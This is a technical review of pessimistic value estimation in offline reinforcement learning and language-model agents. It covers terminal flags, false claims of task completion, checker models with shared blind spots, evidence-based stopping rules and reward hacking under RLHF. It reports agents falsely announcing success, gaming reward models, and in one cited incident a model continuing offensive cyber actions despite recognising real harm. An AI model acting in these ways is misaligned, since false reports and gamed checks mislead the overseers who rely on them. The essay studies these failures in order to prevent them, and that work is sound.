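A terminal flag in the log stops the backup and also implies an absorbing state that is inside the data. A pessimistic agent prefers familiar states, and once it reaches this one, it stays in a familiar state permanently.

This is why Li and colleagues deleted the recorded falls before they trained walking robots on wrong rewards. With a reward of −1 per step and γ = 0.99, staying upright forever would be worth −100, while falling on the first step would be worth −1. If the falls were left in the log, pessimism would not discourage falling, because the log would contain many examples of it. This is an inference, because Li and colleagues do not report training on wrong rewards with the falls left in.

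A coding log has something similar if it contains many runs in which the older agent gave up. Giving up has a recorded value of zero and almost no penalty. If a hard bug takes twelve more steps at a penalty of 0.03 each and the agent has a 30% chance of fixing it, carrying on is worth 0.30 − 0.36 = −0.06, so the agent gives up despite that chance. An algorithm that clips values at zero would value giving up and carrying on equally.

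Terminal flags can also pull an agent towards success. Li and colleagues tested this on 15 simulated robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, such as opening a door or inserting a peg. Each dataset had 10 recordings of a scripted policy and 100 of the same policy with random noise added. Meta-World episodes originally last 500 steps whether or not the arm succeeds. Li and colleagues changed this so that success ended the episode with a terminal flag, while failed attempts ran to the 500-step limit without one. An agent that succeeded therefore reached a state where it could stay forever, whereas after a failed attempt the data ran out.

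The true reward ran from −1 to 0 per step, so the negated reward ran from 0 to 1. An agent that maximised the negated reward would have kept the arm moving without finishing the task. Yet averaged over the 15 tasks, the pessimistic algorithm ATAC succeeded 71% of the time with the negated reward, 72% with a zero reward, and 73% with the true reward.

Results varied widely between tasks. On peg insertion, ATAC succeeded 92% of the time with the negated reward and 82% with the true one, against 58% for imitation. On picking an object out of a bin, it succeeded 37% of the time with the negated reward and 41% with the true one, against 72% for imitation. Imitation also averaged 71% over all the tasks, so on average the wrong rewards did no harm, but pessimism brought no gain either. There was no comparison with the same data without success flags, so the results do not show how much of the success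 was due to the flags.

By a rough calculation, the agent's decision to finish is sensitive to the lowest value ATAC can assign to later steps. With the discount of 0.998 that Li and colleagues used, delaying for 500 steps earns at most 316. ATAC can value what follows as low as −1,000, which discounting shrinks to about −367. Delaying is then worth at most −51, which is worse than finishing, worth at least zero. If the floor were −500 instead, delaying would be worth up to +132, and the agent would have a reason never to finish. The calculation assumes that the arm cannot stay among recorded states for longer than the recordings did.

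The flag has this effect whatever it marks. For example, if a log marks a run as complete whenever the agent announces that it has finished, the state after the announcement is the familiar and permanent one.

### True endings and time limits

The task is over once a patch passes or fails the hidden tests, and no further reward is possible. But a limit of 50 tool calls ends only the recording of a run, and the agent could have gone on to fix the bug.

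If the log marks the cut-off as a true ending, the learner treats the unfinished work as worth nothing. Without that mark, the learner has to estimate the value of the last state, even though the log contains no next action for it. An ordinary learner extrapolates and may overestimate that value, while a pessimistic learner sets it very low, which also lowers its estimates for the earlier steps.

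A pessimistic agent may keep acting as if an old time limit still applied. Suppose its training runs stopped at 50 tool calls, its state includes a count of those calls, and its budget is now 200. Its data still contains nothing beyond the fiftieth call, so it will tend to submit before then. If designers extend the budget without collecting longer runs, a strongly pessimistic agent probably won't use the extra time.

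According to Kobayashi, newer benchmark software has started to distinguish time limits from other endings. In the robot experiment, attempts stopped after 300 steps, or about 15 seconds, and none of the methods treated this cutoff as an ending.

### Shortening the horizon

If penalties add up over steps, one remedy is to use fewer steps. Each of Park and colleagues' 64-step backups would incur one penalty where ordinary backups incur 64, which lowers the total as long as the penalty on a long backup is less than 64 times as large. But an agent that learns from short stretches of an episode can miss important consequences.

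Nidadala and Guthi (2026), in *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove this with three small examples. In each one, the learner sees only segments of H steps from a longer episode:

- Two opening moves lead to identical segments, and the difference between them appears only after the segment ends.
- A greedy action earns +1 each time but triggers a large loss at the end. If H is 10 and the final loss is 100, the greedy policy appears to earn 11 but really earns −89, while a patient policy earns 0.
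- Two routes are different, but the learner's representation makes them look the same until after the segment ends.

Neither more data nor pessimism would help in any of these cases. The segments can be common in the log, so the agent is confident about what it observes and the penalty is small, even though the agent has no information about the rest.

Nidadala and Guthi call a problem *H-sufficient* if any policy that produces the same segments as an optimal policy is also optimal. The coding agent's task would not meet this condition if submitting early looked harmless within the segment but led to a bug report a week later, or if the benefit of carrying on came at step fifteen and the agent looked only ten steps ahead. In both cases, the agent would tend to stop too early. In the greedy example, the agent may instead keep going towards a loss too far ahead for it to see, because it earns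 a little for each step.

The result counts less against long backups than it may seem to. In the greedy example, the learner ignores everything after the segment, but a 64-step backup normally adds an estimate of the value that follows. In the first and third examples, the learner can't see the opening move, so it can hardly be expected to judge that move.

### Correcting the bias

Adding up penalties is appropriate if all the estimates could be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, it is too harsh. Suppose that the penalties in the first example are the standard deviations of independent errors. The uncertainty of the whole plan is then

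√(10 × 0.03² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.11

and not 0.35. Carrying on is worth 0.79, well above 0.65, so the agent finishes the patch. But the errors may well be related. An agent that has misunderstood the hidden tests will misjudge every step in the same way.

An ensemble could avoid both assumptions. Each member would estimate the total value of carrying on and of submitting, and the penalty would depend on how much the members disagree about the *difference*. If they disagree only about how strict the hidden tests are, that disagreement affects both estimates and largely cancels out in the difference. This rule would need its own proof, because the guarantee for pessimistic value iteration does not cover it.

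Designers can also check that the penalty on submitting is realistic. A log usually contains thousands of submissions, so an algorithm that counts them all together will assign a small penalty even to a strange, untested patch. The penalty should instead reflect how much evidence there is about similar patches. Running the tests then reduces the penalty, which gives the agent a reason to test before it stops.

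Several of the other problems come from the log, and designers can correct them before training. The log should distinguish success, failure, giving up and running out of time, because a single flag for all four makes them look equally final. To delete an unsafe ending, designers have to delete the whole final transition and not only its flag. In the walking datasets, the state recorded after a fall was only a placeholder, so removing just the flag would have made the learner bootstrap from a meaningless state.

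For tasks with a fixed number of steps, Li and colleagues suggest adding an extra step that only successful episodes can reach, or ending failed episodes one step early. Otherwise a failed episode can be as long as a successful one, and pessimism won't steer the learner toward success.

Where an ending usually means failure, Kobayashi's remedy is to undervalue it on purpose. Instead of using zero after an ending, the method uses the learner's own estimate of the next state and subtracts a correction. With γ = 0.99 and the paper's default setting, the correction is about

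0.12 × ( |V′ − V| + |r / (1 − γ) − V| )

where V is the estimated value of the current state, V′ that of the next one, and r the reward. Both gaps are small if the robot has settled into a steady state, so the method barely penalises an ending that changes nothing. On the double pendulum with negative rewards, it raised the two algorithms' scores from about 36 to 6,020 and 8,132. It was also the only one of three methods that taught the physical robot to swing, although each method had only three trials.

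This form of pessimism pushes agents away from endings, so it works better when the ending is a failure, such as a fall or an overloaded motor, than when it is completed work. Kobayashi accepts that an agent may keep looking for something better after it has succeeded, and considers this a much smaller problem than learning to fail. Applying the same correction to every ending would discourage a coding agent from submitting its work, even when the patch is finished.

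The most direct remedy is more data on the steps the agent avoids. A mentor could take over some tasks where the older agent used to submit and finish them. This would lower the penalties on further work and show whether the extra ten steps raise the score to 0.90.

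## Does pessimism prevent false claims of success or reward them?

An uncertainty penalty can block a false claim of success if the programs that judge the work score the claim differently. If they all make the same mistake, the penalty favors the false claim, because it subtracts little from the claim's mistaken score and a lot from the score of an honest report that the work is unfinished.

The last section compared submitting with carrying on and assumed that the estimate for submitting was roughly right. That estimate comes from a *completion signal*, which is whatever indicates to the agent or its trainer that the task is done. The signal may be a terminal flag, a test, a checker model that reads the transcript, or the agent's own report, and any of these can be wrong.

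### A penalty on disagreement

Suppose the coding agent has a half-finished patch. It can carry on honestly, which an ensemble values at 0.80 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.20. Or it can announce that the bug is fixed and the tests pass, although neither is true. Four checker models read the announcement and estimate the chance that the task is complete. The agent scores each option by taking the average estimate and subtracting one standard deviation.

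| Option | Checkers' scores | Average | Standard deviation | Penalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on honestly | none | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Fake finish, all convinced | 0.90, 0.90, 0.88, 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| Fake finish, one unconvinced | 0.90, 0.90, 0.20, 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Fake finish, one doubtful | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.45 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 0.58 |

When all four checkers accept the fake finish, the penalty widens its lead from 0.10 to 0.28. When one checker doesn't, the agent rejects the fake, but it would have done so without the penalty because the fake's unpenalized score of 0.70 is already below 0.80. Pessimism changes a bad decision into a good one only in the last row.

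Pessimism can also reward false claims of success. Suppose all four checkers score a fake finish at about 0.70, with a standard deviation of 0.02. An agent that trusts averages keeps working, but the pessimistic agent fakes the finish because its score after subtracting one standard deviation is 0.68, compared with 0.60 for continuing to work.

In general, let m be an option's average score, s its standard deviation and α the strength of the penalty. The agent prefers the fake finish if

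m_fake − α · s_fake > m_honest − α · s_honest

Raising α helps the honest option only if s_fake is larger than s_honest, meaning that checkers disagree more about false finishes than the value estimates disagree about honest work. If they disagree less, a designer who responds to false claims by making the agent more pessimistic will get more of them. This condition is hard to meet because estimating the value of ten more steps of work involves many more sources of uncertainty than judging one finished message.

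The standard deviation of the checkers' scores misses an error they all share. Suppose each score is the true value, plus a bias b that all the checkers have, plus a separate random error. The bias cancels out of every difference between two checkers, so it adds nothing to the spread. Adding more checkers of the same kind averages away the random errors but doesn't change b. A penalty based on counts also misses the error if the log records thousands of false finishes as successes.

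### Why checkers make the same mistake

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) provides the best evidence that checker models share errors. Its main data are 9,876 runs on tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which a program compares the system's final state with the correct one. In 616 of the 1,730 failed runs, the agent claimed in its last message that it had completed an action, such as a refund that was not in the database. Advani sorted the messages with text patterns, and human labels agreed with 91.5% of a sample of 200.

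Advani then asked five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to judge about 300 of the runs. Advani scored each judge on the chance that it would find a random false success more suspicious than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5. No combination of judge and prompt scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification. Confident wording raised the judges' completion scores by 0.27 to 0.36, whether or not the agent had succeeded. In the example above, adding 0.30 to every checker's score would raise the penalised score by the same amount, because the spread would not change.

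Hiding the last message, or everything the agent wrote, did not solve the problem. On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated personal apps, judges that saw only the sequence of commands scored at most 0.54 and treated longer, more complex sequences as a sign of success. The judges were probably wrong about the same runs because they shared this cue, though their low scores alone don't prove it. Newer, stronger models are now available and may do better.

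A much simpler program, which counts words and word pairs and learns from the true outcomes which ones go with false success, did better. On tasks it had not seen in training, it scored 0.83 on tau2-bench and 0.95 on AppWorld. For the same number of flagged runs, such detectors found four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge.

A detector of this kind could restore the disagreement between checkers that pessimism depends on. If four checkers score a false claim of success at 0.90 and the detector scores it at 0.20, the average is 0.76 and the penalised score is 0.45, well below the 0.60 for honest work. Adding one checker that makes different errors helps more here than adding several of the same kind. But the detector was trained on agents that had no reason to evade it, and an agent trained against it might learn to avoid the telltale words.

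Agreement among repeated runs of one agent has the same weakness. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) had Llama 3.1 70B answer 100 questions ten times each by searching for documents. The more similar the network's internal activations were at the fourth step of the ten runs, the less the runs tended to vary in length (correlation −0.35). The agent had, in a sense, settled on a way of working before it finished.

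Settling early did not mean that the agent was right. The average similarity between activations was 0.903 on the 62 questions it usually got right and 0.932 on 21 questions where it was nearly always wrong but tended to repeat the same answer. The difference could be due to chance. A penalty on disagreement between these activations would therefore have been no larger for the repeated wrong answers than for the right ones. Much of the similarity came from runs that had read the same documents, which can lead them to make the same error.

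Mehta and Datta also told the agent, partway through, to commit to a strategy. Its runs then varied 28% less in length than when they inserted neutral text of the same length, but its accuracy was about the same, at 90.8% and 90.2%. The reduction relative to the ordinary agent was smaller and not statistically clear. An instruction can make runs more alike without making the answers better. Mehta and Datta stress that their measure cannot show by itself that an agent committed too soon. Showing that would require evidence that further work would have improved the result.

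Checks by ordinary programs can have shared blind spots too. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tested 14 models three times each on 47 simulated cases, based on real ones in which an advocate helped a patient obtain care, for example by finding out which insurer pays for a walker. The agent reached every required outcome in 921 of the 1,974 runs, but in 254 of those it broke a rule, often by sharing the patient's information without consent. Every checker that tests only the final outcome would count all 254 as successes, so adding more such checkers would not catch the violations. In one case about a mobility scooter, the agent put the same false authorisation on a consent form in all 16 runs that reached the required outcomes.

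### How often agents stop early or claim success falsely

There is no sign that developers trained any of the agents in these studies with pessimistic values, so the figures below show how common the errors are, not that pessimism causes them.

In the customer-service tasks, false claims of success made up 45% of failures in the airline domain and 47% in retail, but only 3% in telecoms. In telecoms, a simulated customer can also act on the system and see whether a repair has worked. This independent checking may explain the difference, though Advani notes that establishing the cause would require more domains like it. The share also varied widely by model, from 13% of failures to 79%. On AppWorld, the share was 76% of failures with an explicit verdict, but those agents used much older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.

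In *Done, But Not Sure*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) separated doing a task from recognising that it is done. They gave 20 models 1,000 tasks in simulated houses, such as finding a lamp and turning it on. The agent saw only its own camera view and was not told whether its actions had worked. It had to finish with a report, which a program compared with the actual state of the house.

Some models often made false reports of success. Claude Sonnet 4 ended 70% of its episodes with one, and GPT-5.4 ended 54%. Across the ten models that Chen and colleagues examined most closely, between 65% and 88% of the false reports came when the agent had made no progress, meaning it had neither moved closer to the target nor changed any relevant object. The agents may have misjudged the situation or used the report to get out of the task, but the experiment could not distinguish between these explanations.

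A mistaken estimate of completion is enough to explain these reports, with no penalty involved. They do not look like the early stopping that a penalty on each further step would produce. In the last section, the agent stopped because its patch already had a penalised value of 0.65. A success report at zero progress is worth nothing if the agent values it correctly, so the agent would prefer to report only if the penalties pushed the value of carrying on below zero.

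Other models made the opposite mistake and failed to report success. InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal in 399 episodes but never reported it in 201 of them, usually moving around the house until time ran out. Doubao-Seed-1.8 reached the goal about as often, in 40% of episodes, but 37% of its episodes ended in a correct report, compared with 17% for InternVL. On average, correct reports came within about two steps of reaching the goal.

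Chen and colleagues then told the agents when an object was too far away to handle or when something blocked their path. Claude Sonnet 4's false reports fell by 23 percentage points, but its correct completions rose by only 0.9 points. Its episodes without any report rose by 8.5 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro's false reports fell by 9.2 points, and its correct completions rose by 13. Pessimism about the completion signal could plausibly produce a result like Claude Sonnet 4's, with fewer false claims but hardly more finished tasks, if the agent doesn't also learn to recognise success.

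In BABA-Bench, 1,053 runs did not reach every required outcome. Of these, 744 (71%) ended because the agent called the "finish" command with required work still open, while 219 reached the limit of 150 actions. In 97% of the early finishes, the agent had already performed at least one operation that could change the case.

The 71% is a rate of premature commitment only if further work would have been worthwhile. When Vasudevan and colleagues gave two models a verified route through each case, the share of runs that reached every outcome without breaking a rule rose from 30% to 92% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and from 44% to 97% for Muse Spark 1.2. The main difficulty was finding the route. An agent that doesn't know whom to call next might gain little from another fifty actions, so some of these early finishes may have been reasonable.

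Falsely claiming that a case is complete is a separate error from leaving it incomplete. Reviewers read the agents' final summaries and found 717 that clearly claimed completion, of which 233, or 32%, were false. The proportion that were true ranged from 30% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 88% for Claude Opus 5. These figures are approximate, because the first two reviewers agreed only moderately and other reviewers settled their disagreements. Even so, most agents that stopped early did not clearly say they had finished, and at most 22% of the incomplete runs included a clear false claim.

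A newer and stronger model was more accurate about its own work. *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that wrote programs to control a simulated two-armed robot on 25 tasks, with three attempts at each. An agent could end an attempt by stating whether it had succeeded, and a hidden program checked the result. The table covers GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, the latter in two software setups.

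| | GPT-6 Astra | Opus 5, reference setup | Opus 5, Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts, of 75 | 55 | 37 | 34 |
| Failed attempts | 20 | 38 | 41 |
| Correctly reported failure | 14 | 14 | 12 |
| Falsely claimed success | 3 | 13 | 11 |
| Made no claim | 3 | 11 | 18 |
| Share of success claims that were true | 95% | 73% | 73% |

When Opus 5 failed and made a claim, the claim was false 48% of the time in both setups. False claims made up a smaller share of all its failures in the second setup, 27% against 34%, because more of its attempts there hit a limit before it could report anything. Astra and Opus 5 each wrongly reported failure only once. These agents were mostly too optimistic about work they had finished, and pessimism should correct that if the completion signal allows it.

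### Requiring evidence before the agent stops

Instead of lowering the score of a doubtful claim, a designer can refuse any claim without evidence. Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, built a rule of this kind:

1. Before the run, the designer lists what the answer must establish and what sort of record can support each item.
2. During the run, the system logs every tool call in a record that the agent does not control.
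3. To stop, the agent submits a certificate that links each of its claims to entries in the log.
4. A fixed program checks that the entries exist, that the calls succeeded, and that they concern the right item and date. It also recalculates any figure that the agent derived from them. If a check fails, the agent has to continue.

To claim that the tests pass, the coding agent would have to cite a successful test run on the final version of the patch. The fake finish has no such record, so the program rejects it even if four checkers score it at 0.90. The agent must then choose among the remaining options, and a penalty on uncertainty can no longer make it pick the fake finish.

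Liu tested the rule on 22 synthetic tasks that involved looking up and combining data. Each run began from either a finished or an unfinished state, with three runs from each. Liu compared the rule with an existing stopping rule, which combines a critic program with a controller that can attempt a recovery, and with a language model that read the whole log and decided whether the agent could stop.

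| Stopping rule | Unfinished work ended too early, of 66 | Finished work wrongly continued, of 66 | Completed with support, of 132 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing critic and controller | 40 | 0 | 92 |
| Language model reading the log | 18 | 21 | 64 |
| Evidence rule | 0 | 0 | 97 |

The language-model critic ended unfinished work less often than the existing rule, but it also rejected 21 of the 66 finished cases. A stricter threshold on an unreliable score tends to produce this tradeoff because it rejects good work along with bad. The evidence rule avoided the tradeoff by checking something more informative than how the answer looked.

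The overhead was modest in this test. On average, each run took 0.9 more turns, about 4,650 more tokens and 2.3 more seconds than under the existing rule, and cost a quarter of a US cent more. The greater burden is probably on the designer's time, since the designer has to write down in advance what counts as done.

The zero in the table also somewhat overstates how well the rule works. Most of the faults that Liu introduced, such as a missing item or a record for the wrong date, were ones the rule's checks are designed to find. Liu tested it with only one language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The program can repeat a calculation, but it cannot judge whether code is well designed or an explanation is sound. The certificate also omits anything missing from the list of requirements. If the list for the scooter case had required only a signed form, the false authorisation would have passed. Liu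 therefore claims only that the log supports the answer, not that the answer is true or the action safe.

### Teaching an agent when it knows enough

An evidence rule prevents the agent from stopping in some cases but does not teach it to recognise when it should stop. *CaRT* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2025) tries to teach this by training on pairs of nearly identical examples, one where stopping is right and one where it is wrong.

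In the medical version, a simulated doctor questions a simulated patient, and a separate model attempts a diagnosis after each answer. Liu and colleagues look for an answer that raises the diagnosis success rate by at least 50% and label the conversation up to that point "terminate". They replace the last question and answer with another pair that leaves the success rate below 30%, and label this version "continue". GPT-4o writes a reason for each label, and a small language model is trained on both the labels and the reasons.

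Conversations that end well also tend to be long, but the two versions in each pair are equally long, so a model trained on the pairs cannot use length to tell which label is right. In three sample conversations, the untrained model rarely chose to stop, however much it had learned about the patient. After ordinary fine-tuning, it stopped more often as the conversation grew, apparently regardless of the content. A model trained on the pairs was most likely to stop just after the informative answer.

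On 102 held-out conversations, half altered in this way, the untrained model chose correctly 57% of the time. Training on pairs raised this to 85%. Adding the written reasons lowered it to 66%, although Liu and colleagues found that reasons improved the method's results overall and made its decisions steadier. The full method also beat ordinary fine-tuning on competition mathematics problems, where the model had to decide when to stop thinking. Its advantage shrank on skin conditions, which the training data did not target.

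CaRT needs a success rate at many points in each training conversation, which means running the diagnostic model repeatedly. It also inherits that model's mistakes. If the diagnostic model reaches the wrong answer and the records list it as correct, CaRT will teach the agent to stop at the wrong moment and give a plausible reason for it.

### Better estimates of what comes next

The decision also depends on the value of continuing. A more accurate estimate of that value has a smaller spread, so a pessimistic agent subtracts less from it. But a long run gives only one outcome, which may be weak evidence about an early step. For example, the agent could make a good edit at step 5 and ruin the patch at step 30.

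Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Value Calibration via Continuation Sharing for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, reduce this noise by pooling runs that pass through the same step. Their method, ConCal, finds runs of the same task in which the agent took the same action in the same state and arrived at the same next state. It then moves each run's estimate towards the average of the group:

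new estimate = own estimate / (n + 1) + group average · n / (n + 1)

where n is the number of runs in the group. Suppose three runs share an edit, and two of them go on to succeed. Their own estimates are 1, 1 and 0, and the average is 0.67. ConCal gives the successful runs 0.75 and the failed one 0.50, so the edit no longer takes all the blame for what went wrong later. The method repeats this backwards through the run, so that earlier steps benefit as well.

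ConCal raised success rates by 2.9 to 6.8 percentage points over GiGPO, a method that relies on each run's own outcome. The tests used two small language models on simulated household tasks and online shopping, and did not examine when the agents stopped. ConCal treats whatever follows the end of a recording as worth zero, even if a limit cut the run short. That could make long continuations look worse than they are, as with the unmarked time limits in the last section.

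In *Before the Rollout Ends*, Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) estimate the outcome of a coding run before it finishes. A language model scores the unfinished run against criteria for that task, such as whether the agent has reproduced the bug or checked its edits. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, using these scores to choose among eight runs solved 67.6% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, compared with 63.4% for the best competing method and 58.6% for a random choice.

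The scores are still a weak guide to any one run. When Yao and colleagues used them in training, the scores ranked two runs in the same order as the real tests only about 60% to 65% of the time. Training on them still gave a success rate of 51.6%, against 49.7% for training on complete runs, and used about half the tokens. Ranking is also easier than deciding when to stop. If every score at a given stage is too high by 0.2, the ranking stays the same. But an agent that compares submitting now with carrying on needs both values on the same scale, and an error of 0.2 could easily reverse its choice.

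Better continuation values would reduce the early stopping that penalties cause, but they wouldn't prevent a convincing fake from scoring higher than honest work. In the example at the start of this section, cutting the standard deviation of honest work from 0.20 to 0.05 raises its penalised score from 0.60 to 0.75, but the fake finish still scores 0.88. Even a perfect estimate would give honest work only 0.80, so the designer has to fix the completion signal.

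### When the agent should stop but carries on

Running too long is often just wasteful. In CodeActionBench, Claude Sonnet 5 made no claim in 70 of its 75 attempts, and 69 of those 70 ended only because it reached a limit. Running too long becomes dangerous when the work itself does harm.

Anthropic describes such a case in an assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models. The models were working on security exercises, and in some incidents they tried to stop. But when researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the setting was not a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, while acknowledging that real harm had become more likely. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack.

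A penalty on uncertain steps might not have helped, because a model with extensive practice on security exercises is familiar with offensive commands. If only solving the exercise is rewarded, stopping earns no reward, so the model has a reason to continue as long as it estimates some chance of success.

A strict evidence rule could make matters worse because it requires the agent to continue when a task is incomplete. An agent that discovers it is attacking a real company should stop, even though it has no certificate of success. The rule should therefore apply only to claims of success, and the agent should always be free to stop and report that the task is unfinished. For a reward-trained agent to use that option, an honest report must also earn more reward than continuing the attack.

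## Does pessimism about learned rewards reduce reward hacking in language models?

Pessimism usually reduces reward hacking in language models. In tests on summaries, chat replies and maths problems, pessimistic methods let developers optimise a model harder before its answers got worse. Some reward hacking remained, and the tests measured answer quality far more than safety.

The reward in this research comes from a *reward model*, a network that scores answers. It resembles the checkers in the last section, but it learns what to look for from human preferences. Nearly all of the research treats a whole answer as one action, so penalties don't add up over many steps and the early stopping described above doesn't arise.

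### How a reward model learns and where it fails

People see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that answer A wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

where r is the score. A lead of one point means A wins 73% of the time, and a lead of two points means 88%. Training adjusts the network until its scores make the recorded choices as likely as possible.

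Developers can then use the scores in two ways. In *best-of-n* sampling, the language model writes n answers and returns the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), training changes the language model so that its answers score higher. RLHF usually includes a behaviour constraint, which lowers the score by β times the KL divergence from the starting model. The divergence can still exceed 100 nats under RLHF, compared with about 8.4 nats when choosing the best of 12,500 answers.

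Both methods favour answers that the reward model overrates, which is the optimizer's curse again. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured the result using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. The gold model labelled the comparisons, smaller models learned from them, and a language model then optimised the smaller models' scores. At first the gold score rose too, but eventually it fell while the smaller models' scores kept rising. For RLHF, the gold score follows

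d · (a − b · log d)

where d is the square root of the divergence, and a and b depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). Adding a behaviour constraint did not measurably improve the gold score at any given divergence.

More preference data helps, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter model. The best quality they could reach grew with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons, though log M fitted almost as well. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises that square root by only about 40%. In their theory, the divergence worth allowing grows with log M, so ten times as much data justifies only about 2.3 more nats of divergence.

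### Using several reward models

Reward models that seem equally accurate can disagree about the answers that optimisation finds. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models of the same size to judge summaries, varying only the random seeds. On ordinary pairs of summaries, the largest models agreed with people 71.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But given the same 16 summaries, two models pretrained with different seeds chose different ones more than half the time. Their rankings also diverged further as RLHF went on.

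In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested two pessimistic rules on ensembles of five reward models. One takes the lowest score, and the other subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average. A gold model again replaced human judges, and in some runs the researchers flipped 25% of its labels to imitate disagreement among people.

In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, neither pessimistic rule led to over-optimisation, but plain averaging did when the labels were noisy. In RLHF, the pessimistic rules reduced over-optimisation, and adding a behaviour constraint with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it. With a single reward model, eliminating it required a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final quality.

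Eisenstein and colleagues used real human preferences and got less encouraging results. On summaries, best-of-n with a single reward model beat the starting model 85.3% of the time. An ensemble whose members shared their pretraining raised this to 87.3%, and one whose members were pretrained separately raised it to 90%. Both ensembles averaged their members' scores, with no penalty for disagreement. Pessimistic rules did slightly better than averaging only on summaries with smaller reward models. Much of the improvement therefore came from combining diverse models rather than from pessimism.

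Eisenstein and colleagues found that some reward hacks persisted when they averaged the scores of an ensemble of reward models. After training for helpfulness, about half of the answers were lists, compared with 8% in the preference data. Training on summary preferences doubled the length of the summaries, and training for factual accuracy made them shorter and removed numbers. A penalty on disagreement among the models would have had little effect, because they all rewarded the same changes. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that enlarging an ensemble does not remove a bias its members share.

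### How large should the penalty be?

Coste and colleagues found the multiple of the variance by trial and error. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) derived a multiple from the behaviour constraint.

Let p be the probability distribution over an answer's true reward. An imaginary adversary may replace p with a less favourable distribution Q, but pays β for every nat by which Q diverges from p. The *effective reward* is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

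r̃ = min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p) }

To solve this, let Z be the average of e^(−r/β) under p, and let Q*(r) = p(r) · e^(−r/β) / Z, which moves probability towards low rewards. Writing out the divergences shows that for any Q,

E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p) = β · KL(Q ‖ Q*) − β · log Z

The first term on the right is never negative, and it is zero when Q = Q*. The minimum is therefore −β · log Z. If p is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then log Z = −μ/β + σ²/(2β²), and

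r̃ = μ − σ² / (2β)

Suppose β = 0.5, so the penalty equals the variance. One answer has a mean score of 2.0 and a spread of 1.0, and another has a mean of 1.6 and a spread of 0.3.

| | Mean | Spread | Penalty | Effective reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Second answer | 1.6 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 1.51 |

The penalty reverses the ranking of the two answers. If the starting model is equally likely to write either one, the best policy writes the first 2.2 times as often as the second without the penalty, but writes the second 2.8 times as often as the first with it. The first answer ranks higher again once β exceeds about 1.14.

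A larger β keeps the policy closer to the starting model and makes the penalty smaller. The ensemble rules are special cases, because the effective reward approaches the average score as β grows without limit and the lowest score as β shrinks to zero.

The variance version can penalize an answer too heavily when scores are far from normally distributed. Suppose eight reward models score an answer at 2 and two score it at 0. With β = 0.1, the variance formula gives about −2, lower than any of the scores, while the exact expression −β · log Z gives 0.16. Variance estimates are also rough, and Hahami and colleagues put the typical error at about 71% for an ensemble of five.

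The formula also gives limited guidance on how heavily to penalise uncertainty. For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues use one β for both the behaviour constraint and the adversary. With β set to 0.01, the constraint weight in Coste and colleagues' experiment, the formula would multiply the variance by 50, a hundred times the value that worked best in their best-of-n tests. Hahami and colleagues ran no experiments of their own. Their formula subtracts the variance term because it guards against the worst case. They also show that a Bayesian derivation without an adversary gives μ + σ²/(2β), which *rewards* uncertainty.

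### Retraining the reward model

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, build the pessimism into a single reward model. Their method, PET, starts from an ordinary reward model and looks for the scores r that minimise

V_r(best-of-64) − V_r(reference) + c · (error on the recorded preferences)

where V_r is the average score under r. At each step, PET samples 64 answers, finds the one that r scores highest, and lowers its score relative to the reference model's answers. The last term resists any change that contradicts the data, with a strength set by c. An answer keeps a large lead only if the recorded preferences support it. ATAC, the offline method described earlier, applies the same idea to values.

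Xu and colleagues then trained a one-billion-parameter model to write summaries, with and without a behaviour constraint. The win rate is how often a larger language model preferred the trained model's summary to one written by a person.

| Reward model | Win rate with constraint | Divergence | Win rate without constraint | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 9.2 | 7.2% | 192.6 |
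| PET | 36.0% | 11.6 | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without the constraint, training on the ordinary reward ruined the summaries, while training on the PET reward gave the best result in the table. That result was only 0.6 points better than the usual combination of an ordinary reward and a constraint, so on this task pessimism replaced the constraint but added little quality. Pessimism helped more on a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, where PET without a constraint scored 98.3 and ordinary RLHF with one scored 91.8. The classifier that scored these reviews had also labelled the training data.

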